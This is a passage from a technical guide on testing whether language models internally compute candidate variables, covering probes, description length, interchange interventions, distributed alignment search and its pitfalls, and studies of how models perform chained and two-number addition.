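3. They retrain on all 20 and encode the next 20, and continue with blocks of roughly doubling size until the last 5,000.

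For K classes and a first block of t₁ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Sending everything without a probe would take about 40,900 bits. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, the later blocks cost almost nothing.

Voita and Titov's probe on ELMo's word vectors was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones, would have been negative. But the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the tags given the vectors, was 302,000 for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while ranking them by description length gave the right order for all ten.

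Code length is clearly better than accuracy as a test for memorization, but it doesn't solve the problem with sums, because addition is a simple rule that a probe can learn from few examples. Comparing the code length for b with that for a − n would be more informative.

### New values and new wordings

Besides holding out values, the researcher can borrow two checks that *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists for probes of moral judgment. The first is to reword the prompts, for example by changing `b=a+4` to "b is 4 more than a". The second is to build test prompts that reverse any correlation between b and a surface feature in the training data. If larger values of b tended to appear in longer prompts, for example, the test prompts would pair small values with longer prompts.

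The study instead paired sentences that shared the same morally loaded verb, so that single words would be weak cues. A classifier using only single words scored 0.63. The probe scored 0.85 on sentence constructions absent from its training data, which makes it unlikely that it relied on a surface cue. But a probe that adds operands could still pass all these tests if the model encodes the operands the same way in each wording.

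### Prompts the model gets wrong

When the model answers incorrectly, the value it used for a variable may differ from the true value. Suppose it answers the running prompt with 16, which implies b=8, although the true value of b is 7. The researcher can train a probe on prompts the model answered correctly, then apply it to this one to see whether the probe outputs 7 or 8.

If the probe returns 8, its output reflects the model's mistake, since a probe that added 3 and 4 would return 7. At the end of the prompt, however, the activation may already hold the answer 16, and a probe can halve 16 as easily as it can add. A result from before the `2` is much stronger evidence, because the model can't have computed the answer yet.

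If the probe returns 7, the result is ambiguous because the model may have computed b correctly and then doubled it incorrectly, or the probe may have added the operands itself. Some wrong answers, such as 15, are no use because they don't imply a whole number for b.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) keeps only examples with correct final answers. This gives cleaner training labels, but the true and implied values never differ on those examples. Another option is to train separate probes for the correct digit and the digit the model outputs, as *The Shape of Addition* (2026) does at each of 36 layers.

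### Properties the task never needed

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present. Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on a task that did not require tense, and the encoders still encoded it. Pretrained word vectors did not fully explain this. When one typical encoder design started from random vectors, probes for tense scored 63.1% if the encoder was trained on past-tense pairs alone and 63.8% if it was trained on ordinary data, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

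The next experiment used a synthetic task with no pretrained vectors and no natural language. The network saw two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. In one version, a random half of the strings also contained a c at a random place after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Shrinking the network's representation made the c harder to read without hurting the main task. This suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have room for it, and a residual stream with thousands of dimensions has plenty.

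A probe may also rely on different information than the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 12% of the features most aligned with a truth probe were among the features to which the model's output was most sensitive.

### Labels that are too fine

Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a low score that a property is absent. The model may encode the variable in a form that the probe can't read, as in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), where a linear probe failed on digits that a probe designed for circular patterns could recover. Or the label may be more detailed than the task requires. If the running prompt asked only whether c is greater than 10, the model would only have to compute whether b is greater than 5, so a label with 17 values would be too detailed.

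*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) used the value of every variable after each line of a program as its label. The model probably didn't represent all of these values. Decoding from the best layer recovered the full set only 8.90% of the time, and the value of an assigned variable 30.87% of the time. Interventions suggested that the model tracked only the variables relevant to the question.

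Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, tested directly for a label that was too fine. The task takes four numbers from 0 to 15 and computes

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

answer = z₃ mod 8

Adding 8 to z₂ never changes the answer. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. If z₂ were 12, z₃ would be 13 and the answer would still be 5. A model therefore needs at most the remainder of z₂ after division by 8, and can ignore which of two possible states produced it.

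Most of Belay's paper concerns models built to pass through z₂ and z₃. For this experiment, he trained three ordinary four-layer transformers only on the final answer, and all three solved all 4,096 held-out problems. He then trained linear probes on one model's activations at five token positions after each layer, using 6,144 examples for training and 3,072 for testing. He had set the criteria for success in advance.

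| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Best of 20 sites | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ (16 values) | 6.25% | 23.80% | 70% |
| z₂ mod 8 (8 values) | 12.5% | 45.54% | 90% |
| which of the two states with the same remainder | 50% | 50.39% | 75% |

A probe that got the remainder right 45.54% of the time and guessed the rest with a 50% chance of being right would get the full state right 22.8% of the time, close to the 23.80% that Belay found. So the probes seem to have been able to read only the part of z₂ that affects the answer.

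But the coarser label failed too, even though the model was perfect at the task. One possible reason is that the model never forms z₂. The answer is also (5a + 5b + 5c + d) mod 8, and a network can add those terms in any order. Belay suggests that the information may be distributed or nonlinear, and he limits his conclusion to one model, 20 sites and linear probes. Because no site passed, he didn't intervene on the activations or probe the other two models.

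Neither set of labels would have been suitable for training a decoder at those sites. With the 16-way labels, the decoder would have had to guess between two states on every example.

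## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the variable

A probe that reads b=7 perfectly can't show that the model used this value to reach 14. To test that, the researcher has to change b inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match. The usual method, called interchange intervention or activation patching, copies part of an activation from the model's run on one prompt (the source) into its run on another (the base).

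### The interchange intervention

Let the base be the running prompt, where b=7 and the answer is 14. The source is `a=5, b=a+4, c=b+1, c=?`, where b=9 and the answer is 10. The test has four steps:

1. The researcher runs the model on the source and saves the activation at one layer and token position.
2. The researcher runs the model on the base and, at the same layer and position, overwrites part of the activation with the saved numbers.
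3. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model outputs an answer.
4. The label program solves the base with b forced to 9, which gives 18, and the researcher compares the two answers.

If the model also outputs 18, the copied numbers seem to have contained b, and the model has doubled the new value. An output of 14 means the copy had no effect, and 10 means it transferred the source's finished answer. The source adds 1 to b instead of doubling it so that a copied answer can't also be 18.

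This pair is still flawed because both prompts add 4 to a. If the copied numbers carried a instead of b, the model would compute (5+4)×2 and answer 18 anyway. Changing the source to `a=5, b=a+3, c=b+1, c=?` fixes this. Now b=8, so moving b gives 16, moving a gives 18, moving the added number gives 12, and copying the answer gives 9.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the model and the program agree after the change:

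IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{ M(xᵢ; h ← sᵢ) = P(xᵢ; b ← b(sᵢ)) }

Here M is the model, P is the label program, xᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source of pair i, and h is the part of the activation that the researcher overwrites. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that this score depends only on the program's final answer, not on the steps that lead to it. So two programs that give the same answers after every swap get the same score.

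The table shows an invented tally for 200 pairs like the corrected one, all of which the model answers correctly when left alone.

| Output on the example pair | What the copied numbers seem to carry | Pairs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | b | 156 |
| 14 | nothing that the model uses | 24 |
| 18 or 12 | one of the operands | 6 |
| 9 | the finished answer | 5 |
| anything else | unclear | 9 |

The IIA is 156/200, or 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 84%. The researcher should check whether the failures have anything in common. Suppose 110 of the pairs have a single-digit b in both prompts, and the swap works on 104 of them (95%) but on only 52 of the other 90 (58%). The model may well use b for small sums and do something else for large ones.

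How much of the activation the researcher should copy depends on the token position. At the 4 in `b=a+4`, the activation can't contain the answer yet, so the researcher can copy all of it and still expect the answer 16 if the model later uses the information stored there. At the final token, copying the whole activation would probably copy the answer as well, so the researcher has to find the part that carries b.

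### Distributed alignment search

A model is unlikely to keep b in one convenient number out of 4,096. It may spread the value across many of them, each of which also carries other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) for this situation and introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS looks for a rotation of the activation after which a few coordinates carry the variable. For the running prompt, it works as follows:

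1. Choose a layer, a position and a number of coordinates k, and start with k random directions at right angles to each other. These form the columns of a matrix P.
2. Take a training pair and replace the base activation with h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base). This gives the base the source's values along the k directions and leaves the rest alone.
3. Run the remaining layers, and measure how much probability the model gives to the program's answer, 16.
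4. Adjust P by gradient descent to raise that probability, without changing the model's weights.
5. After many such pairs, fix P and calculate the IIA on pairs that weren't in the training set.

The held-out pairs should include new combinations of operands and, if possible, a new operation. If DAS has found the directions that encode b, intervening on them should also work when the base prompt triples b, even if every training prompt doubled it.

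Researchers originally searched manually for k, the number of rotated coordinates to swap. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu and colleagues replaced this search with a mask that has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, so training also determines k. A researcher can look for several variables at once by giving each its own group of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this version, which also reserves a group for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

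### Results on the MIB benchmark

To compare methods for finding variables, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built a benchmark, *MIB* (2025). They wrote a small program for each task, discarded prompts that the model got wrong, and measured the IIA for one variable at a time. These are their results for Llama-3.1 8B, with the average across layers first and the best layer in brackets:

| Task and variable | DAS | Mask | Mask, PCA | Mask, SAE | Whole activation |
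|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Multiple choice: answer letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Science questions: position of the answer | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Science questions: answer letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Two-digit addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
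| City facts: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City facts: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City facts: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

The mask methods learn which of a fixed set of coordinates to copy. These coordinates can be the activation's own numbers, its principal components (PCA), or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to split activations into many features. Only DAS learns the directions themselves, and it had the highest average on every variable in the table. Mueller and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary", and measured the squared error in predicting the model's preference between the two names. DAS had errors of 2.20 for the variable recording the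 repeated name's position and 2.08 for the name itself. Copying the outputs of whole attention heads gave errors of 2.45 and 2.82.

In the multiple-choice tasks, Mueller and colleagues separated the answer's position from its letter, much as 16 and 9 separate b from the finished answer. If the source's correct option is fourth and its letters differ from the base's, copying the position into the base run should produce the base's fourth letter, while copying the answer letter should produce the source's letter. DAS found the position well, scoring 91% at its best layer. By contrast, every method did well on the answer letter at some layer, and copying the whole activation scored 100%, as expected once the model has computed its answer.

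A label program for addition would naturally record the carry. With 17+25 as the base and 30+47 as the source, copying the source's carry into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues chose the source at random in half the pairs, and about half of those swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Swaps that never changed the model's answer would therefore score about 25% overall.

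Mueller and colleagues' example of the other kind of pair is 17+75 with 11+71 as the source. Replacing the carry in 17+75 with the source's carry should give 82, but 82 is also the source's answer. If the other pairs in that half are similar, a method that just copied the source's answer would score about 50%, which makes the 65% for DAS on Llama much less impressive. On Gemma-2, DAS scored only 35% at its best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a way that these methods can't find. Either way, the carry would make a poor label for a decoder.

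The scores for the city facts need a similar correction. Half of those swaps should change nothing, so swaps that had no effect would score 50%. The 58% average for country is only a little better than that.

Muratore and Mathis's method performed about as well as DAS on this benchmark, given the same data and training budget, without running a program to get the expected answers. The researcher supplies the possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce, and the method takes the rest from the target model's own outputs. This could help test variables in tasks that are hard to program, although training a decoder would still require labels from another source.

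### When the swap does the addition

Like a linear probe, DAS can compute a sum that the model hasn't computed. Suppose the activation holds the operands 3 and 4 on two separate axes, as the point (3, 4), and the model reaches 14 as 3×2 + 4×2 without computing b. The source activation is (5, 3), with a sum of 8. DAS can pick the diagonal direction, along which only the sum varies. Copying the source's value along that direction moves the base to (3.5, 4.5), and the model then computes 7 + 9 = 16. The swap passes the test even though the model never uses b, because it changes the operands themselves, to values that no prompt contains.

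Geiger and colleagues found something similar in their original experiments. They found perfect alignments for two yes/no variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another. However, the subspace for entailment decomposed into separate representations of the two words, while the subspace for equality did not decompose in this way.

For the running prompt, the researcher can run DAS for a and for n at the same site, on pairs in which both operands differ. If the site holds only b, neither search should succeed, because the source's b=8 doesn't determine whether a was 5 or 6. If moving a alone changes the answer to 18, the model may still be using the operands there. The researcher should then try a later layer or position, where the model may have added them.

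### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a learned swap can also work by switching on a normally inactive part of the model. They describe one direction in the activation that differs between the prompts but does not affect anything later in the model, and another that could change the output but has the same value on both prompts.

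Suppose the base activation is (0, 0), the source activation is (4, 0), and the output depends only on the second number. Copying the whole activation gives (4, 0), so the output stays the same. Copying only the component along the diagonal gives (2, 2), which changes the output. The prompts differed only in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, but the partial copy turned that difference into a change in the second number, which was 0 for both prompts.

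Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. DAS found a direction inside one of the model's feed-forward layers that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Feed-forward layers are especially prone to this problem because their internal activations have many directions that don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps in the residual stream less risky. They also used DAS elsewhere in the model to find a direction for the same variable, and that direction held up under further experiments.

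Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing that even good explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as dormant. Makelov and colleagues give an equivalent description in which the layer contains two directions whose effects on the output normally cancel out. They think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs for a real purpose.

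A decoder trainer doesn't have to settle this, because copying the whole activation provides a reference without any training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the example above, one diagonal moves the second number by +2 and the other moves it by −2, for a total of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

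Tanyel and Ayvaz found that interventions with distributed alignment search (DAS) often have a larger effect than copying the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing a movie review with one of the opposite sentiment shifted the model's preference between "terrible" and "great", but intervening on a single DAS direction just before the output shifted it three times as far. Inside the models, DAS also had a larger effect than the whole-activation copy at most sites, including some where the copy had no significant effect. The usual training loss rewards larger effects without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the real input change, most of the excess disappeared.

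IIA can miss this problem because it measures only whether the answer is right. The researcher should also record how much each swap changes the model's relative scores for 14 and 16. Copying the whole activation at the 4 in `b=a+4` should change them at least as much as copying only the part that supposedly carries b. If copying the whole activation has no effect but copying only the DAS directions produces 16, that result shouldn't count as verifying the label.

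### Maps that are too flexible

DAS uses a rotation, but a researcher could train a separate neural network to find the variable instead. Suppose the model has memorised the answer for every pair of operands and looks it up using a code for the pair, such as "3 and 4". A flexible enough separate network could decode the operands, add them to get b=7, replace 7 with 8, and convert that into the code for "3 and 5". The model would then look up that pair and answer 16. The IIA could be perfect even though b was computed only in the separate network.

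*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) argues that with no limit on the map, almost any network can be matched to almost any program. The paper's maps reached an IIA of 100% on the Mary-and-John task with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

Non-linear methods have nevertheless produced some of the best scores on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two such entries, both extensions of DAS. For country on Llama-3.1, the two methods scored 78% and 79% at the best layer, compared with 64% for DAS. For the position of a multiple-choice answer, the more flexible method raised the best score from 91% to 94%. Only the simpler method was scored on the carry, where it matched DAS at 65%. Arad and colleagues caution that the new methods need further checks,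 because the methods may have learned the variable themselves.

Muratore and Mathis allowed only linear maps to address this problem. That seems the right default for choosing training labels, where wrongly accepting a variable is usually worse than missing one. It doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because a rotation was enough to add two operands above, and Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' finding that even linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy. A useful control is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search scores well there too, the map is too flexible for its score to be much evidence about the trained model.

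### Deleting a direction

Some studies test whether a model uses a variable by deleting the direction w that a probe uses to read it. They scale w to length 1, replace each activation h with h − (h·w)w, and measure how much worse the model does. Yuhang Jiang argues in *Refit the Probe* that this often deletes very little. He tested small networks that track a changing state, such as how deeply a series of brackets is nested. In every case he checked, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy. On the bracket task, the new probe on the transformer was still 100% accurate, even though the deletion had reduced the model's own performance by nearly a third.

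If the model stores a variable twice, deleting one copy can leave the other intact. Suppose b = 7 is stored as (7, 7) and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, 7), and a new probe can still read b from the second. Whether the model fails depends on which copy it uses, so neither a large nor a small drop in performance shows whether it needed b.

Jiang instead keeps removing directions and retraining the probe until no linear probe beats guessing, then deletes all of those directions from the running model. For comparison, he also deletes an equal number of random directions. On two of his tasks, the models had lost between 0% and 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when he deleted one direction. They lost between 78% and 98% in nine of ten cases when he deleted the larger sets, and at most 3.9% when he deleted random sets of the same size.

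The tenth case was more mixed. In one training run, Jiang removed everything a linear probe could read, and the model still solved the task as well as before. The method is also harder to apply to larger models. In his pretrained models, which have 130 and 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 attempts reduced the probe to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions. A non-linear version of the variable might survive in any of these tests.

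An interchange intervention avoids part of this problem because the researcher predicts a particular answer. Damaging the model can easily make its answer wrong, but is much less likely to make it 16. A swap can still fail if the model holds a second copy of the variable. If the researcher changes (7, 7) to (8, 7) and the model uses the second number, the answer stays at 14. Before dropping a label because swaps had no effect, the researcher should try larger subspaces and swap several positions at once.

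It also helps to intervene at layers besides the one where the probe did best. In Jiang's 160-million-parameter model, the probe for brackets did best at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Programs that the data can't separate

A successful swap supports the label program only over the alternatives the researcher has considered. In Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues' *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), image classifiers learned to read three handwritten digits whose ink colour changed with the size of the digit. The networks trained on 60,000 examples and made no errors on held-out images, so labels based on shape and labels based on colour would both have matched their outputs perfectly. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with the shape labels in 26% of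 cases, as often as the colour labels did.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind can't fix this if the combinations that would separate the explanations never occur. Their method starts with a list of candidate programs and an upper limit on the cost of an intervention, for example how many variables it may change. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find an allowed intervention for which two remaining candidates predict different results.
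2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.

The process stops when the remaining candidates all predict the same result for every allowed intervention. If the original list included the true program, these candidates all predict the real system correctly for these interventions. With yes/no answers, telling eight candidates apart takes at least three interventions in the worst case. For the digit classifiers, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

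In the running prompt, one candidate adds and then doubles, while another doubles each operand and then adds. Moving b doesn't separate them, because both predict 16. Moving a alone at a site that appears to hold b separates them, because the first candidate predicts no change if the model has finished adding, while the second predicts 18.

The guarantee holds only if the true program is on the list. Khanzadeh and colleagues also tested a network that bypassed an internal unit that every candidate program relied on. Some certificates covering that unit were wrong, and the procedure did not detect the errors. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the faulty certificates, so it makes sense to reserve some random interventions for a final check.

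### Building the variable into the model

A researcher can build a model that is certain to contain b instead of searching for b in an existing model. Tracr, a compiler released by Lindner and colleagues in 2023, translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Whoever writes the program knows which coordinates hold each variable at each layer, so the labels are correct by construction.

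Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, comes closer to ordinary training. The researcher reserves some coordinates for b and trains the network both to answer normal prompts correctly and to give the program's answer after those coordinates are swapped. In the running example, the network would learn to output 14 normally and 16 when the reserved coordinates hold the source's value. Gupta and colleagues used a stricter version in 2024 to train InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known internal structure.

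These models are useful for checking whether intervention tests give the right answer. One model can be built to add and then double, and another to double each operand and then add. A search for b should succeed on the first and fail on the second, but the calculation with (3.5, 4.5) suggests that plain DAS could succeed on both. Even models with known structure can be hard to analyze. Mueller and colleagues used InterpBench to test methods that identify which connections a model relies on. The best method had an 81% chance of ranking a real connection above an irrelevant one, compared with 44% for random rankings.

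Much of this certainty disappears with an ordinary language model. A compiled transformer keeps its variables in separate coordinates and does nothing else, whereas a language model may spread b over thousands of numbers, store it more than once, or never compute it. Interchange intervention training can't show what a model would have done without that training, because the training put b in the reserved coordinates. Belay's probes couldn't reliably read an intermediate value from an ordinary transformer, although his purpose-built models computed that value. A decoder trained only on purpose-built models would also learn a much tidier format than the one it will later have to decode.

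### Deciding what to do with each label

There is no agreed pass mark for IIA, so it's best to choose one before running the tests, based on the scores expected from an intervention that has no effect, one that copies the answer, and one on a random subspace. If moving b works on 78% of pairs, up to about a fifth of the decoder's training labels may describe a value that the model isn't using. Restricting the labels to single-digit sums, where moving b worked on 95% of pairs in the invented tally, would remove most of that error.

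The table uses the corrected source prompt with b=8. A label that fails at one layer or position may still pass at another.

| Can a probe read b on new prompts? | What happens after the swap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The model answers 16, and moving either operand alone does nothing | Keep the label at this site |
| Only a coarser version, such as whether b is above 5 | Swaps change the answer only when they change the coarser value | Coarsen the label and repeat both tests |
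| Yes | The model gives the predicted answer for single-digit sums but not for larger ones | Restrict the label to single-digit sums and test it on new pairs |
| Yes | The model answers 16, but moving a alone gives 18 | Drop the label here and test a later layer or position |
| Yes | The model answers 9 | Drop the label here and test before the model has the answer |
| Yes | The model still answers 14, even with larger subspaces and several positions | Drop the label, since the model may hold b without using it |
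| Yes or no | DAS directions give 16, but copying the whole activation at the 4 gives 14 | Drop the label unless another test supports it |
| No | Only a non-linear map gives 16, and it also works with random weights | Drop the label |
| No | No swap gives 16 | Drop the label |

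## Intermediate results in arithmetic

A program that generates addition problems can label the operands, each digit of the answer, each carry and, in multi-step problems, the running totals. The evidence that pretrained language models compute these values is good for final answers, patchy for running totals and poor for carries.

### Running totals in chained sums

Kudo and colleagues set problems at five levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of calculations, whether an equation uses a variable before the problem gives its value, and whether there is an irrelevant equation. The models wrote out their solutions. For `A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?`, the expected solution is `A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6`.

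The table shows the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B at any layer and position, before the model starts writing and afterwards.

| Level | Example | Before writing | While writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `A=1+B, B=2; A=?` | A 35.8%, B 100% | A 100%, B 100% |
| 2 | `A=2+3, B=1+A; B=?` | A 49.2%, B 21.6% | A 100%, B 94.7% |
| 3 | `A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?` | A 17.9%, B 50.5% | A 97.4%, B 100% |
| 4 | `A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=?` | A 17.2%, B 47.7%, C 43.7% | A 100%, B 100%, C 23.7% |
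| 5 | `A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=?` | A 18.1%, B 22.6%, C 50.6% | A 100%, B 100%, C 100% |

Before the model starts writing, a probe can reliably read only one value, B at level 1, which the problem states outright. For every calculated value that the answer depends on, the probe's accuracy first passes 90% in the equation where the model writes that value, such as `B=5` or `A=6` at level 3. Kudo and colleagues found the same pattern at level 3 in all nine models they tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters.

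At level 3, five of the nine models had a best score of exactly 17.8% for A before writing, which is probably what a constant guess gets. Scores for B, which takes only one calculation, ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%. So the models seem to make some progress on B while reading, but little or none on A.

At level 4, the irrelevant variable C is almost as readable as B before the model starts writing. This is in tension with Kudo and colleagues' suggestion that the model avoids computing values it doesn't need. The difference between B and C appears only later, when the model needs B but not C.

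Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations for one equation across four layers with activations from another problem, then checked whether the model wrote the other problem's value. In Qwen2.5-7B at level 3, the 5 in `B=5` usually changed when they replaced the activations for the `B=2+3` just before it in the written solution. Replacing the activations for the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect, although it had a weak effect in some other model families. The 5 in `A=1+5` depended on the written `B=5` and not on the earlier sum, so the model was probably using the stored result instead of adding again.

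These swaps replace whole activations, including any trace of the operands, so they don't isolate B. They also can't rule out that the model computed B while reading the problem. The written solution repeats `B=2+3`, so the model could have stored the result early without needing it later.

A running total is a good label only after a probe can read it and before the model writes it down. Probe accuracy rises a few tokens before the digit appears, but by then the value is what the model is about to write.

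Kudo and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B answer immediately, as in the running prompt, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 77.8%. The best probes reached 69.1% for B and 40.8% for A before the model began its answer, and 79.2% and 80.7% afterwards. None passed the 90% threshold, but that is a harsh standard when the model gets 22% of the problems wrong. It would be more useful to measure how accurately probes read B on the problems the model solves, and to test whether changing B there changes the answer. Lin and colleagues' swaps did give evidence that a model can keep running totals without written steps, but their model was small and trained from scratch on equations in order.

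### Running totals in vectors

Researchers can also train a model to work through a problem in vectors instead of words. In one method, CODI, the same model learns to solve problems in two ways, by writing out the solution and by producing a short series of vectors. Training also makes the model's activations just before the answer more similar between the two. Researchers can use the intermediate results in the written solutions to choose which values to look for in the vectors.

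One group of researchers tested a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B with six vector steps. In a typical problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more. Each member then recruits another 2. The written solution would be 3+5=8, then 8×2=16, then 8+16=24. The researchers filled 20 templates of this kind with different numbers.

Applying the model's output layer to the vectors showed which token each one favoured. The third vector favoured the first intermediate result, 8, and the fifth favoured the second, 16. This was usually true even when the model's final answer was wrong. The final answer didn't appear in the vectors, because the written solutions used in training left out the last step.

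The team then replaced individual vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate values, but replacing the third or fifth vector reduced accuracy when the values differed. In a more specific test, the team replaced the fifth vector with an average from problems with a different second result. In the example, changing 16 to 24 should change the answer to 8+24=32. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often.

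One reason may be that the model can partly solve the problem from the prompt alone. To prevent this, the team averaged the prompt's activations over 50 versions with different numbers, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors from problems with different values didn't help.

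This is better evidence for running totals than the probes on Qwen, because values moved from one problem to another still work. But CODI trains the vectors alongside written reasoning, which may be why they hold the same results as that reasoning. A model that learned to reason in vectors without written examples might store something else. All the problems also needed two intermediate results, so a decoder trained on them could learn that the first result is always in the third vector and fail on longer problems.

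### How models add two numbers

Several studies have found that language models add numbers differently from the way taught in school, which is to add the units, carry if necessary and then add the tens. The school steps are a natural choice of labels for a single addition, but they may not match the model's intermediate results.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, which reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. On problems such as `226-68=`, attention heads, which move information between tokens, copied the operands and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers then produced the answer. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at that position, from layer 16 onwards.

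Within those feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for most of the computation. Most of them responded to a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24, for example, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the model's scores for numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first operand, or to results with a certain remainder after division. For 226−68, many neurons each slightly raise the score of the answer, 158, though none identifies it alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

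They classified 91% of the important neurons into types like these. Switching off one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that matched its pattern, and by less on other problems. The researchers chose the types by looking at the neurons, so other categories might describe the neurons just as well.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix C multiplied by

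[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry places the number on a line according to its size. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle where positions repeat every T numbers, so the circle for T=10 gives the last digit. Together, the line and the circles form a kind of helix.

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle. For 17+25, the 10-circle has 36° per unit, so 17 is at 252° and 25 is at 180°. These add to 432°, which is the same as 72° and represents a last digit of 2. On the 100-circle, 61.2° and 90° add to 151.2°, which represents 42.

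Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the real activation for an operand with the one their helix formula predicts. In GPT-J, this raised the model's score for the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. At the final token, a helix for a+b also worked well. The formula worked less well for multiplication and integer division, where a general-purpose summary of the activations did better.

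A third account comes from work by Lindsey and others (2025) on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarizes it as two parallel pathways, one for coarse and one for fine-grained numerical processing. For 17+25, an estimate that the answer is between 38 and 47, combined with an exact last digit of 2, would be enough to give 42.

These accounts may be partly compatible. For instance, a neuron that responds to results ending in 2 could be responding to input from the 10-circle, and Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as one part of a larger mechanism. All of the accounts support using the final answer, its approximate size and its last digit as labels.

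Naganna and colleagues provide some evidence that the answer label holds across wordings. In three Llama 3 models, they found a small set of neurons that were important for sums in all three formats they tested: equations, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. But they copied the activations at the last token in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer, so the copying may simply have transferred that answer. Their comparison with activations from a different sum can't rule this out, because transferring the answer to a different sum wouldn't fix the error either.

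### What this means for "carry = 1"

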